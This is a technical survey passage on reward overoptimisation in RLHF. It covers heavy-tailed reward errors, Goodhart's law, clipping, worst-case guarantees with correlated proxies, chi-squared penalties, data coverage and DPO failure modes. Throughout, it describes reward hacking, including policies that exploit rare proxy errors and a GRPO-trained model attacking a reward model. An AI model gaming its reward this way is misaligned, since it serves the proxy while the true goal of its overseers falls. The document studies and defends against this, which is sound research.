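Light-tailed reward errors can still do harm if they are not independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal. The proxy is exact except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with mean 0 and variance 4. A proxy score of 10 almost always comes from this noisy range, because noise of 10 is five standard deviations from the mean, while a true reward of 10 is ten. As selection for high proxy scores becomes stricter, the average true reward approaches 1, the top of the noisy range. (The paper gives the limit as 0.) If the noisy range were −2 to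 −1 instead, the average would approach −1, below the initial policy's average of 0.

Something similar can happen when answers are simply right or wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers Gaussian proxy scores for both kinds of answer. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-n first improves and then gets worse. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

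n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)).

With means one unit apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, this happens at about 260 samples, or a KL distance of 4.6 nats. These tails are light, so the bound on average error applies, but at that distance the bound is too large to rule out a fall.

Dependence between the true reward and the error is not always harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that when the two are jointly Gaussian and the true reward has the larger variance, stricter selection keeps raising the true reward, whatever the correlation. The paper builds on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm.

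Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct an example in which true reward is exponential with mean 1 and large errors occur mostly on responses with little true reward. If the chance of an error above t is again 1/t², keeping only responses with a proxy reward above 20 reduces the average true reward from 1 to about 1/400. This selection keeps about one response in 400, so the resulting policy is about 6 nats from the initial one. The example shows how little true reward responses with extreme proxy rewards can have, but not that a policy at very small KL would lose as much.

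Dependence may also explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall even though open reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation, though they allow that the reward models in that study may have had heavy-tailed errors.

### What the tails of reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the generated texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The generated texts are the better guide because a real initial policy does not write random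 tokens.

Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring sequence received 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched the initial policy would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from it and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

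The team cautions that they measured the tails of the reward, not of the error, although a light-tailed reward with heavy-tailed errors would be unusual. They also note that they searched a tiny part of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences, and they expect heavy tails to be more common in future sources of reward because many real-world quantities, such as financial returns, are heavy-tailed.

Sample size is a further limit. A sample of 16,000 texts provides little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the policy in the 1/t² example relies on events that occur once in 100 million. Gui and colleagues proved that no finite set of responses can rule out a later fall in best-of-n performance. In their simulations with Student-t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true reward peaked and fell within 512 samples at every correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, it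 was still rising at 512, so a test that stopped there would miss the eventual return to the starting value that theory predicts for this heavy tail.

### Bounded and clipped rewards

The strict result does not apply to any real language model, because a model with a limited context length has finitely many possible responses, so their rewards have a maximum. If the errors lie in an interval of width R, the average error can change by at most R√(K/2), which approaches zero as K does.

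This bound is of little use when R is large, though. Even if the 1/t² errors are capped at 20,000, moving 0.1% of the probability above 10,000 still raises the average error by about 15 at the same KL of 0.01 nats. The bound on the change at that KL is more than 1,400. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it can take large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

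*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* tested large but finite rewards in training. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with GRPO. They raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses but gives extreme scores much more influence. With the higher powers and a KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed, while proxy reward generally kept climbing. Gold reward levelled off instead with penalties based on Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10, which penalise large density ratios more heavily. The order-2 divergence is a function of the chi-squared divergence, which has its own guarantees. The researchers used the same penalty coefficient throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so part of the difference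 may come from stronger regularisation.

*Clipping* limits extreme proxy scores by replacing every score above a ceiling with the ceiling. In the earlier example, one response in 1,000 is an exploit with a true reward of −5. Clipping the proxy at 2 makes exploits tie with the best 2.3% of ordinary responses. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, true reward rises to about 2.06 as n grows and stays there. A ceiling of 3 is too high, because exploits then make up 43% of the responses at the ceiling and true reward ends at about −0.2.

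Clipping also has a drawback when large rewards are genuine. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward were clipped.

True reward can fall at higher KL even when rewards are bounded. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this in *Chasing the Tail*, with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a proxy that reverses the order of the best responses. If the proxy reverses the top half, the tilted policy's average true reward rises from 0.50 to a peak of 0.63 at about 0.58 nats, then falls back to 0.50 as β goes to zero. But they find that a proxy that ranks only the top 10% correctly comes close to the best possible curve at moderate KL.

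For bounded rewards, the relevant tail is the share of responses close to the maximum. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of this tail for each prompt to decide how cautiously to select responses. A "heavy" tail here means that many responses score near the maximum, whereas the theorems of Kwa and colleagues concern unbounded tails.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rules out heavy tails by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that some reward function available to the learner is within a fixed distance ζ of the true reward on every response. If the proxy were that accurate, its average error could not exceed ζ at any KL, so the guarantee would hold however far the policy moved from the initial policy. But a single badly overrated response is enough to make ζ large, and no one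 can check every response.

### Whether training would find such policies

Theorem 3 proves that a bad policy exists near the initial one, but it doesn't prove that training will reach it. In the 1/t² example, a million responses from the initial policy would have only a 1% chance of including an error above 10,000. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports the view that training may not reach such a policy. Its theoretical analysis of policy-gradient training finds that reward errors can be benign on responses with low initial probability.

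A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* argued that training would probably have to sample some of the extreme responses to learn such a policy, and that their rewards would stand out enough for developers to catch them. An author accepted the criticism in a reply and changed a claim that detecting such a policy could be "impossible" to "difficult". The remaining worry was that future training methods might optimise better or leave no visible outliers.

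The rarity of large errors gives less protection if errors of different sizes share a cause. With a 1/t² tail, one response in 100 has an error above 10 and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. If the same feature produces all of these errors, the policy can learn it from the smaller ones and then exaggerate it.

Deliberate attacks show that training can find extreme reward errors. In a second experiment, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. The setup was artificial, because the attacked reward model received token IDs from another model's vocabulary and was not given the prompt.

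Kwa and colleagues think ordinary KL-penalised training is more likely to keep increasing both reward and KL than to settle at almost zero KL. If so, true reward could grow too. But with a fixed KL budget, they expect true reward to end up near its starting value, because once the proxy reward is already very high, making rare exploits more extreme raises it using less KL than improving ordinary responses does. They base this on a toy model and have not proved it.

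## Worst-case reward analysis around the initial policy

The guarantees so far rest on assumptions about the tails of the reward errors. *Robust analysis* starts from the evidence about the true reward instead. It considers every true reward that the evidence allows, and scores each policy by the one under which it does worst. If U is the set of possible true rewards, the *guaranteed gain* of a policy π is

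min over R in U of (E_π[R] − E_π₀[R]).

The initial policy always has a guaranteed gain of zero. A policy with a positive guaranteed gain beats the initial policy whichever reward in U is the true one.

### Possible rewards and nearby policies

U is a set of rewards and the KL ball is a set of policies, but they are easy to confuse because KL can define both. A developer might keep the policy within 5 nats of the initial one and, separately, consider every distribution of rewards within 0.1 nats of the reward model's predictions. Neither limit determines the other, and the guaranteed gain is also defined for policies outside the KL ball.

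Guarantees are still local, even with no limit on the policy. Labellers usually compare responses from the initial policy or a similar one, so their comparisons constrain the true reward only for responses that policy can give. If the initial policy never gives some response, U contains rewards that are arbitrarily low for that response, and the worst-case reward of any policy that does give it has no lower bound.

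Evidence about rare responses is weak too. Suppose we know only that the true reward has mean 0 and variance 1 under the initial policy. A response with a probability of one in a million could then have a true reward of nearly −1,000. A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would have a mean true reward about 10 standard deviations lower, yet its KL from the initial policy would be only 0.08 nats.

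### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy reward *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward, over responses from the initial policy, is r > 0. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the initial policy.

Their definition allows the proxy to be badly wrong on rare behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. A policy that controls some of the cars can raise the average speed by stopping one of them on a slip road, so that motorway traffic never has to let anyone in, but the cars behind it wait for ever.

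A learned reward model is r-correlated with the true reward if it is accurate enough on the initial policy's responses. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if its mean squared error on those responses is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. The stronger bound r ≥ √(1 − ε) also holds, because even the best linear prediction from the learned reward leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance unexplained. A mean squared error of 36% of the variance therefore guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8.

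From here on, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the initial policy. Let g be the proxy gain in these units, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the density ratio under the initial policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (g − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r.

The proof uses the proxy minus r times the true reward, which has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the initial policy. Its average under the new policy equals its covariance with the density ratio under the initial policy. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which here is √(1 − r²) · √χ². So g minus r times the true gain is at most this product, and rearranging gives the bound.

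A weaker correlation lowers the largest possible guarantee, even though the bound divides by r. Because g can't exceed √χ², the bound is at most √χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which increases with r.

The appropriate measure of distance from the initial policy depends on what is known about the reward errors. When the errors were assumed to be sub-Gaussian, the bounds could be stated in terms of KL. A known correlation between the proxy and true rewards limits only the variance of the errors, which may still have heavy tails, so the appropriate distance is the variance of the density ratio.

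### The exact worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the exact guaranteed gain when U contains every reward with correlation r to the proxy:

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The formula comes from splitting both the true reward and the density ratio into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder. Write p for the proxy in standard deviations. Every reward in U has the form

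r·p + √(1 − r²) · e,

where e has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with p under the initial policy. The density ratio splits in the same way into

1 + g·p + h,

where h has mean 0 and is also uncorrelated with p. The coefficient of p is g because the proxy gain is the covariance of p with the density ratio. The total variance of the density ratio is χ², and the term g·p accounts for g² of it, so h has variance χ² − g².

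The true gain is the covariance of the true reward with the density ratio, which equals r·g + √(1 − r²) · Cov(e, h). The evidence determines only the mean and variance of e and that e is uncorrelated with p. In the worst case, e is therefore proportional to −h, and Cov(e, h) is −√(χ² − g²).

The remainder h covers every change to the policy that isn't proportional to the proxy score. Drift unrelated to the proxy, such as opening responses with a particular word more often, lowers the guaranteed gain because the true reward might penalise it. A density ratio linear in the proxy would have no remainder, but if the proxy is unbounded, that ratio would be negative for low-scoring responses, which is impossible.

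Both formulas are positive for exactly the same policies, namely those with

g / √χ² > √(1 − r²).

The exact formula is never lower than the earlier bound, but it doesn't certify any additional policies as improvements. The ratio on the left must exceed 0.6 when r = 0.8 and 0.92 when r = 0.4, so in the second case the policy can drift only a little.

### A Gaussian example

The following numbers are calculated from the two formulas, assuming that the proxy is normally distributed under the initial policy and has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward. For the exponentially tilted policy, KL = g²/2 and χ² = exp(g²) − 1. The last column gives the true gain, 0.8g, in the benign case, where the average true reward is a linear function of the proxy score.

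| KL (nats) | Proxy gain g | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact guaranteed gain | Gain if the relation is linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.34 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 2.00 | −2.99 | −2.63 | 1.60 |

The guaranteed gain peaks at about 0.34 standard deviations near 0.3 nats and reaches zero near 0.9 nats. If the relation is linear, the true gain keeps rising. The guaranteed gain can therefore start falling long before performance does, and a negative value doesn't mean the policy has got worse.

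For small KL, the guaranteed gain is approximately r√(2K) − √(2(1 − r²)) · K. The first term is the square-root law multiplied by the correlation, and the second is much smaller. In terms of d = √K, the gain has the same form as the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted. This doesn't explain their curve, because they measured one gold reward throughout, while the guaranteed gain uses a different worst-case reward for each policy.

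For the tilted policy at 0.9 nats, the worst-case true reward is 0.8 for a response with a proxy score of 2, −3.5 for a score of 3, and about −24 for a score of 4. This reward function still has a correlation of 0.8 with the proxy because the initial policy rarely produces scores that high.

Exponential tilting gives a weak guarantee because its density ratio grows exponentially with the proxy score. Best-of-n gives a stronger one because its density ratio never exceeds n. Its chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), so with the same Gaussian proxy its guaranteed gain peaks at 0.54, for n = 4 or 5, and stays positive up to n = 21. At n = 21 its KL is 2.1 nats, more than twice the KL at which tilting loses its guarantee.

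In this example, no policy can guarantee more than about 0.56 standard deviations. The policy that achieves this maximum has a density ratio that is linear in the proxy score and cut off at zero. It is close to the initial policy even though the search for it had no KL budget.

### When no policy has a guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive. With r = 0.5, their example reduces to three equally likely pairs of prompt and response:

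| Prompt and response | Proxy reward | True reward | Another possible true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, response A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 1, response B | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Prompt 2, only response | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Always answering A to prompt 1 raises both the proxy and the true reward. But the reward in the last column also has a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, and under that reward B is the better answer. We can't tell the two rewards apart by their correlation with the proxy, so any change to the policy might do harm. The exact formula is negative here too, so the problem isn't caused by a loose bound.

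Much of the correlation comes from differences between prompts, which a policy can't change. If only a fraction w of the proxy's variance lies between responses to the same prompt, g can't exceed √(w·χ²), and no policy has a guarantee unless w is greater than 1 − r². In the example, w is 1/4 but would have to exceed 3/4. Developers can avoid this problem by subtracting each prompt's average reward before they measure the correlation. This loses nothing, since comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine that average.

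### Tests of the chi-squared penalty

The bound suggests penalising √χ² instead of KL. Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy against a 70-million-parameter proxy, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. They tried nine coefficients for each penalty, with five random seeds each. The table shows the best coefficient for each penalty. GPT-4o mini judged the win rates against the initial policy.

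| | Median true reward | Median win rate | Range of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 16.37 | | |
| No penalty | 9.16 | | |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 51.5% | 11.9% to 53.8% |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 52.8% | 52.0% to 54.0% |

The medians are close, and the KL runs varied by more than the gap between the medians. The chi-squared penalty was more dependable, since all five of its seeds beat the initial policy, while one KL seed hacked the proxy and won only 12% of comparisons. The median true reward under the chi-squared penalty also exceeded the initial policy's at five of the nine coefficients, compared with two for KL.

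Choosing the best coefficient required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. The language-model runs also penalised χ² itself rather than its square root, so they tested the general idea more than the exact objective.

In tasks with many steps, the distance has to cover the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy reward prioritised reducing the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the initial policy's actions, but it eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The initial policy's true reward was −72,600. Penalising changes in actions left it slightly lower, at −73,400 with KL and −74,800 with chi-squared. A chi-squared penalty on the distribution of situations and actions together raised it to −47,600. For a model that writes a single response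 to each prompt, penalising changes in actions is the same as penalising changes in situations and actions together.

### Training on the exact worst case

Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise the exact guaranteed gain. This requires the density ratio, which they estimated with a second network trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the initial policy's. They used a similar language-model setup, again with a 70-million-parameter model for the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model for the true reward, and set r to 0.4.

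Their policy reached a true reward of 16.32, compared with 15.97 for the initial policy, 16.12 for an ensemble of reward models and 16.51 for the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Its guaranteed gain was −0.10 standard deviations, against −1.84 for the Laidlaw method. The policy with the better worst case had a slightly lower true reward. Both policies improved on the initial policy, though neither was guaranteed to.

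A guaranteed gain of −0.10 also means that training fell short of its own objective, since the initial policy scores zero.

The reported figures are also inconsistent. The proxy gain was 0.84 standard deviations and the true gain was 5.38. With r = 0.4, a proxy gain of 0.84 and a worst case of −0.10 imply a chi-squared divergence of about 0.93. No policy can raise any reward by more than √χ² standard deviations, which is about 0.97 here and far below the reported true gain. Either the estimated density ratios were far too small, or the standard deviations don't describe individual responses. The worst-case figures may still rank the two policies correctly, but they aren't reliable as guarantees.

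The estimates also matter in the other environments. Liu and colleagues found that longer training of the second network reduced the share of behaviour that the initial policy never shows. They also warn that the network may miss rare events, which dominate the worst case.

### Other forms of pessimism

Correlation is only one way to define the set of possible rewards. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward of each response as a distribution of possible values, such as the scores from an ensemble. An imaginary adversary may replace this distribution with a worse one, but pays η for each nat of KL divergence between the two. By the entropy inequality, the response is then worth

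−η ln E[exp(−reward/η)],

which is known as the *entropic risk*. For a normal distribution, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2η.

The formula connects the three ensemble rules that Coste and colleagues tested. It approaches the average score when η is large and the lowest score when η is close to zero, and for normal distributions it is the average minus a variance penalty. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2, and the other two give it −2:

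| η | Entropic risk | Mean minus variance/(2η) |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |
| approaching 0 | −2.00 | falls without limit |

At η = 0.25, the variance penalty lowers the response's value below the lowest score any model gave it, a value that no weighting of the ten scores could produce. Taking the lowest score is appropriate only if the reward models might be arbitrarily wrong, and it discards the ensemble's other information. Variances are also hard to estimate, with a relative error of about 71% for five models.

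The coefficient η controls how far the adversary may change the rewards, while β controls how far the policy may move. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity but note that they need not be. When they are equal, a developer who lowers β to let the policy move further also makes the reward more pessimistic.

These rules choose the worst case separately for every response. In *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues choose a single worst reward function for the whole policy, and prove that this is less conservative than penalising each response. Suppose there are two possible reward functions. One gives response A a value of 1 and response B a value of −1, and the other reverses them. Taken separately, each response has a worst case of −1, but a policy that gives each one half the time averages 0 under either reward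 function.

Their set of reward functions comes from the last layer of the reward model, which computes the score as a weighted sum of internal features. The set includes every function whose weights lie within a confidence region around the learned ones. This region is wide in directions where the comparisons contain few examples, so this guarantee is also strongest near the data. The theory behind the guarantee assumes an infinitely wide network.

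*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) lets the adversary choose any reward model but penalises it for fitting the comparisons badly. Under mild conditions, the resulting problem is equivalent to DPO plus a term that trains the policy to imitate a baseline, such as the preferred responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO alone can shift probability onto responses that no labeller has seen. An adversary can lower the reward of such responses without fitting the comparisons any worse, so the pessimistic policy avoids them. The method is limited to responses that the initial policy could give, and its guarantee depends on how well the comparisons cover the policy used as the benchmark.

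### Whether worst cases are too cautious

Critics object that worst-case methods guard against reward functions nobody would have. A true reward of −24 for a response with an excellent proxy score looks far-fetched, and a policy that must allow for it will give up real improvements.

But some plausible errors come close to the worst case. In the earlier example, where one response in 1,000 is an exploit, a proxy that gives exploits a score of 5 has a correlation of 0.95 with the true reward. The guaranteed gain of best-of-n peaks at 1.1 standard deviations near n = 17 and reaches zero just above n = 200. The true gain peaks at 1.9 near n = 50 and reaches zero near n = 470. At n = 1,000, the policy has lost 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 2.4 in the worst case. The guarantee is conservative here, but the decline it allows for does occur.

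Another response is to rule out implausible rewards. In one version of their method, Liu, Sun and Zheng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. The guaranteed gain then becomes positive, at 0.20 standard deviations in the traffic simulator and 0.65 in a simulation of pandemic policy. But these guarantees hold only if the assumption is true, and the true rewards in these tests also depended on commute time and political cost, which the proxies left out. When the set of possible rewards included those features, the guaranteed gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

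Zhang, Ton and colleagues make their method less cautious by scoring the policy relative to reference responses, such as good human answers or samples from the initial policy. Uncertainty that affects all responses equally then cancels out. It also cancels out of the guaranteed gain in this section, because that gain measures the change from the initial policy.

Correlation-based methods also need a value for r, and a poor choice can hurt performance. In the traffic simulator, Liu, Sun and Zheng tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a higher true reward than the initial policy. Imperfect optimisation is a more likely cause of the failures at low r than excess caution, which can't explain them because a perfectly cautious policy would have stayed at the initial policy.

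They suggest estimating r from a sample of responses with known true rewards and using the lower end of a confidence interval. With 200 responses and a sample correlation of 0.80, the standard 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 0.84. That interval assumes roughly normal rewards and can be badly wrong when the errors are rare. In the exploit example, a sample of 200 responses has an 82% chance of containing no exploits. The estimated correlation would then be exactly 1, and the method would apply no penalty.

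## Data coverage: all policies or only nearby ones

*Coverage* is how well the responses labellers compared represent those the fine-tuned policy gives. It determines how far accuracy on the training data carries over to that policy.

### From training error to error on the policy's responses

Suppose the reward model's error has a root mean square of ε over responses from the initial policy. The new policy gives each response w times as often, where w is the density ratio, so

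E_π[error²] = E_π₀[w · error²].

If w never exceeds C, the root mean square error on the new policy's responses is at most √C · ε. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a finer bound on the average size of the error:

E_π|error| ≤ ε √(1 + χ²).

The new policy's *coverage coefficient*, C_π, is the average density ratio over its own responses, and it equals 1 + χ². A high value means poor coverage.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that is exact except on one response. That response has an initial probability of 1/n⁴, and the model overrates it by n. With n = 100, ε is 0.01. A policy can exploit this error at a small KL, as with the earlier one-in-a-million response. If it gives the response 1% of the time, the average error rises to 1.

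Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the proxy reward minus the KL penalty, and let π* be any comparison policy. Since π̂ does at least as well as π* on the proxy objective, its shortfall on the true objective, or *regret*, is at most the amount by which the proxy underestimates π*'s reward plus the amount by which it overestimates π̂'s. The underestimate depends on how well the data cover π*, which is fixed, but the overestimate depends on how well they cover π̂, which is unknown before training. Training also favours policies whose reward the proxy overestimates. The simplest guarantees therefore require good coverage of every policy that training might produce.

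### Global and local coverage

*Global coverage* holds with constant C if no policy gives any response more than C times as often as the initial policy does. A policy could always give the initial policy's least likely response, so the smallest valid C is one divided by that response's probability. If a 100-token answer has a probability of 1/2 at each token, its probability is about 10⁻³⁰, and C is at least 10³⁰.

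*Local KL-ball coverage* applies the same limit only to policies within K nats of the initial one, with a constant C_K. Song and colleagues prove that this is enough for online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the regret is at most of order C_K · ε. They set K to 2R/β, where the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. Exponential tilting multiplies no probability by more than exp(2R/β), so the KL divergence from the initial policy can't exceed 2R/β. For DPO, they prove a similar bound with the global constant C, and show that DPO can fail without global coverage.

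Song and colleagues warn that C_K is always finite but can be enormous, so they have to assume that it is reasonably small. If a policy gives some response with probability q, the density ratio for that response can be as large as exp(K/q). At K = 1 nat, that is 7.4 for q = 1/2, about 22,000 for q = 1/10 and about 10⁴³ for q = 1/100.

Taken literally, this assumption is hardly weaker than global coverage. A policy within 10 nats of the initial one could give the answer whose initial probability is 10⁻³⁰ about 15% of the time, so C_K is only about seven times smaller than C. The proof works with a much weaker assumption, because RLHF aims for tilted policies, whose density ratios are at most exp(2R/β). With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 7.4 at β = 1, which gives a useful guarantee, but about 5 × 10⁸ at β = 0.1, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

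### How DPO can leave the KL ball

DPO's loss involves only the responses in its dataset, and DPO never samples from the policy it is training. The counterexample that Song and colleagues construct has three responses, and the initial policy gives only A and B. With β = 1 and some illustrative rewards, it looks like this:

| Response | Initial probability | True reward | Optimal policy | Possible DPO policy | DPO's implicit reward |
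|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.24 | −0.1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.10 | infinite |

The implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both A and B. The difference between them is correct, so the policy predicts preferences perfectly. But the error lowers the probabilities of both A and B, and the remaining probability, about 10%, goes to C. This makes the KL infinite and the penalised objective minus infinity, although the true reward falls only from 0.73 to 0.57. The same error is more harmful when β is smaller. At β = 0.1, 63% of the probability would go to C.

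If the reward model's scores are bounded, C's probability stays at zero, because tilting multiplies its initial probability of zero by a finite number. IPO has the same weakness as DPO. Its loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so a policy can minimise the loss exactly and still output C most of the time.

The problem remains in real language models, which give every response some probability. If C had an initial probability of 10⁻¹², the same DPO policy would have almost the same training error. Its KL would be about 2.4 nats and its density ratio on C about 10¹¹.

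Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that it is unclear whether DPO would ever return such a policy. In this example, DPO's loss is the same for that policy and the optimal one, so the policy that training returns depends on the optimiser and the network. Rafailov and colleagues did observe DPO moving probability onto unseen sequences in their artificial task.

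### Adding an online KL penalty to DPO

Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty estimated from the current policy's own responses. These extra responses need no labels. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with three random seeds per method, and GPT-4 judged the summaries:

| Parameters | Method | Win rate | KL (nats) |
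|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often and stayed closer to the initial policy. The comparison is not at equal KL, so part of the improvement may come from moving less far. It also doesn't test the coverage bound, because the bound allows any amount of regret at this KL. The largest density ratio is at least exp(KL), which is more than 10¹¹ at 27 nats.

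With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, HyPO won 30.7% of length-adjusted comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% before training. HyPO had a length penalty here, and it took 18 hours to train, compared with 3 for DPO. It still did worse than PPO on summaries. Song and colleagues suggest that coverage may not explain the whole advantage of online reinforcement learning, and that separate reward models may also generalise better.

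### When the policy class is too small

Good coverage doesn't guarantee that DPO improves the policy, even with unlimited data. Gopalan and colleagues construct an example with three responses, A, B and C. The initial policy gives each one a third of the time, so no density ratio can exceed 3. The model has a single parameter θ and gives A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can't raise the probability of A without lowering that of B.

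Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. Labellers tend to prefer A, so DPO raises θ, which lowers the probability of B, the best response. At β = 2 the policies are:

| Response | True reward | Initial policy | DPO | Best penalised policy in the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| B | 3 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average true reward | | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.13 |

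The average true reward falls, whereas reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would have raised it. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO. This is compatible with the theorem of Song and colleagues because that theorem assumes that DPO finds an accurate implicit reward, and no policy in this class has one.

The example also needs the comparisons to cover some pairs poorly, even though the initial policy covers every response well. If labellers compared all three pairs equally often, as they would with pairs drawn from this initial policy, DPO would lower θ and the average reward would rise.

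Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each training response an adjustable offset that absorbs the part of the reward the policy can't represent. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

Separate reward models can have a similar problem. Hong and colleagues point out that existing guarantees for KL-regularised learning assume that the set of candidate reward functions includes the true one. The sample-size results below also need this assumption.

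### How many labels each condition requires

Zhao, Ye and colleagues calculated how many labels are enough to reduce the regret on the penalised objective to δ in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024). The table compares their results with older ones. The example figures use β = 1, δ = 0.01, C = 1,000, C_K = 100 and D = 10. They show only relative sizes, because the formulas leave out constant factors and the number of candidate reward functions.

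| Coverage condition | Labels needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global, older analysis | C²/δ² | 10¹⁰ |
| Local, older analysis | C_K²/δ² | 10⁸ |
| Local, new analysis | C_K/(βδ) | 10,000 |
| Reward-level, new analysis | D²/β² + 1/(βδ) | 200 |

Local coverage replaces C with C_K, so it saves data only to the extent that nearby policies are better covered. The larger saving in this example comes from the KL penalty. A policy's regret on the penalised objective equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. If both policies are exponential tilts with slightly different rewards, that divergence grows with the square of the reward error. The mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the regret shrinks at the same rate. Older analyses bounded the regret by the error itself, which shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of labels.

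Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows like the smaller of 1/(βδ) and 1/δ², so the advantage disappears once β is as small as δ. For preference comparisons, the upper bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

The constant D measures coverage of reward functions rather than policies. D² is the smallest number such that, for any two candidate reward functions, their squared difference at any one response is at most D² times the average squared difference under the initial policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, a well-spread initial policy can make D² about as small as d, however many responses there are.

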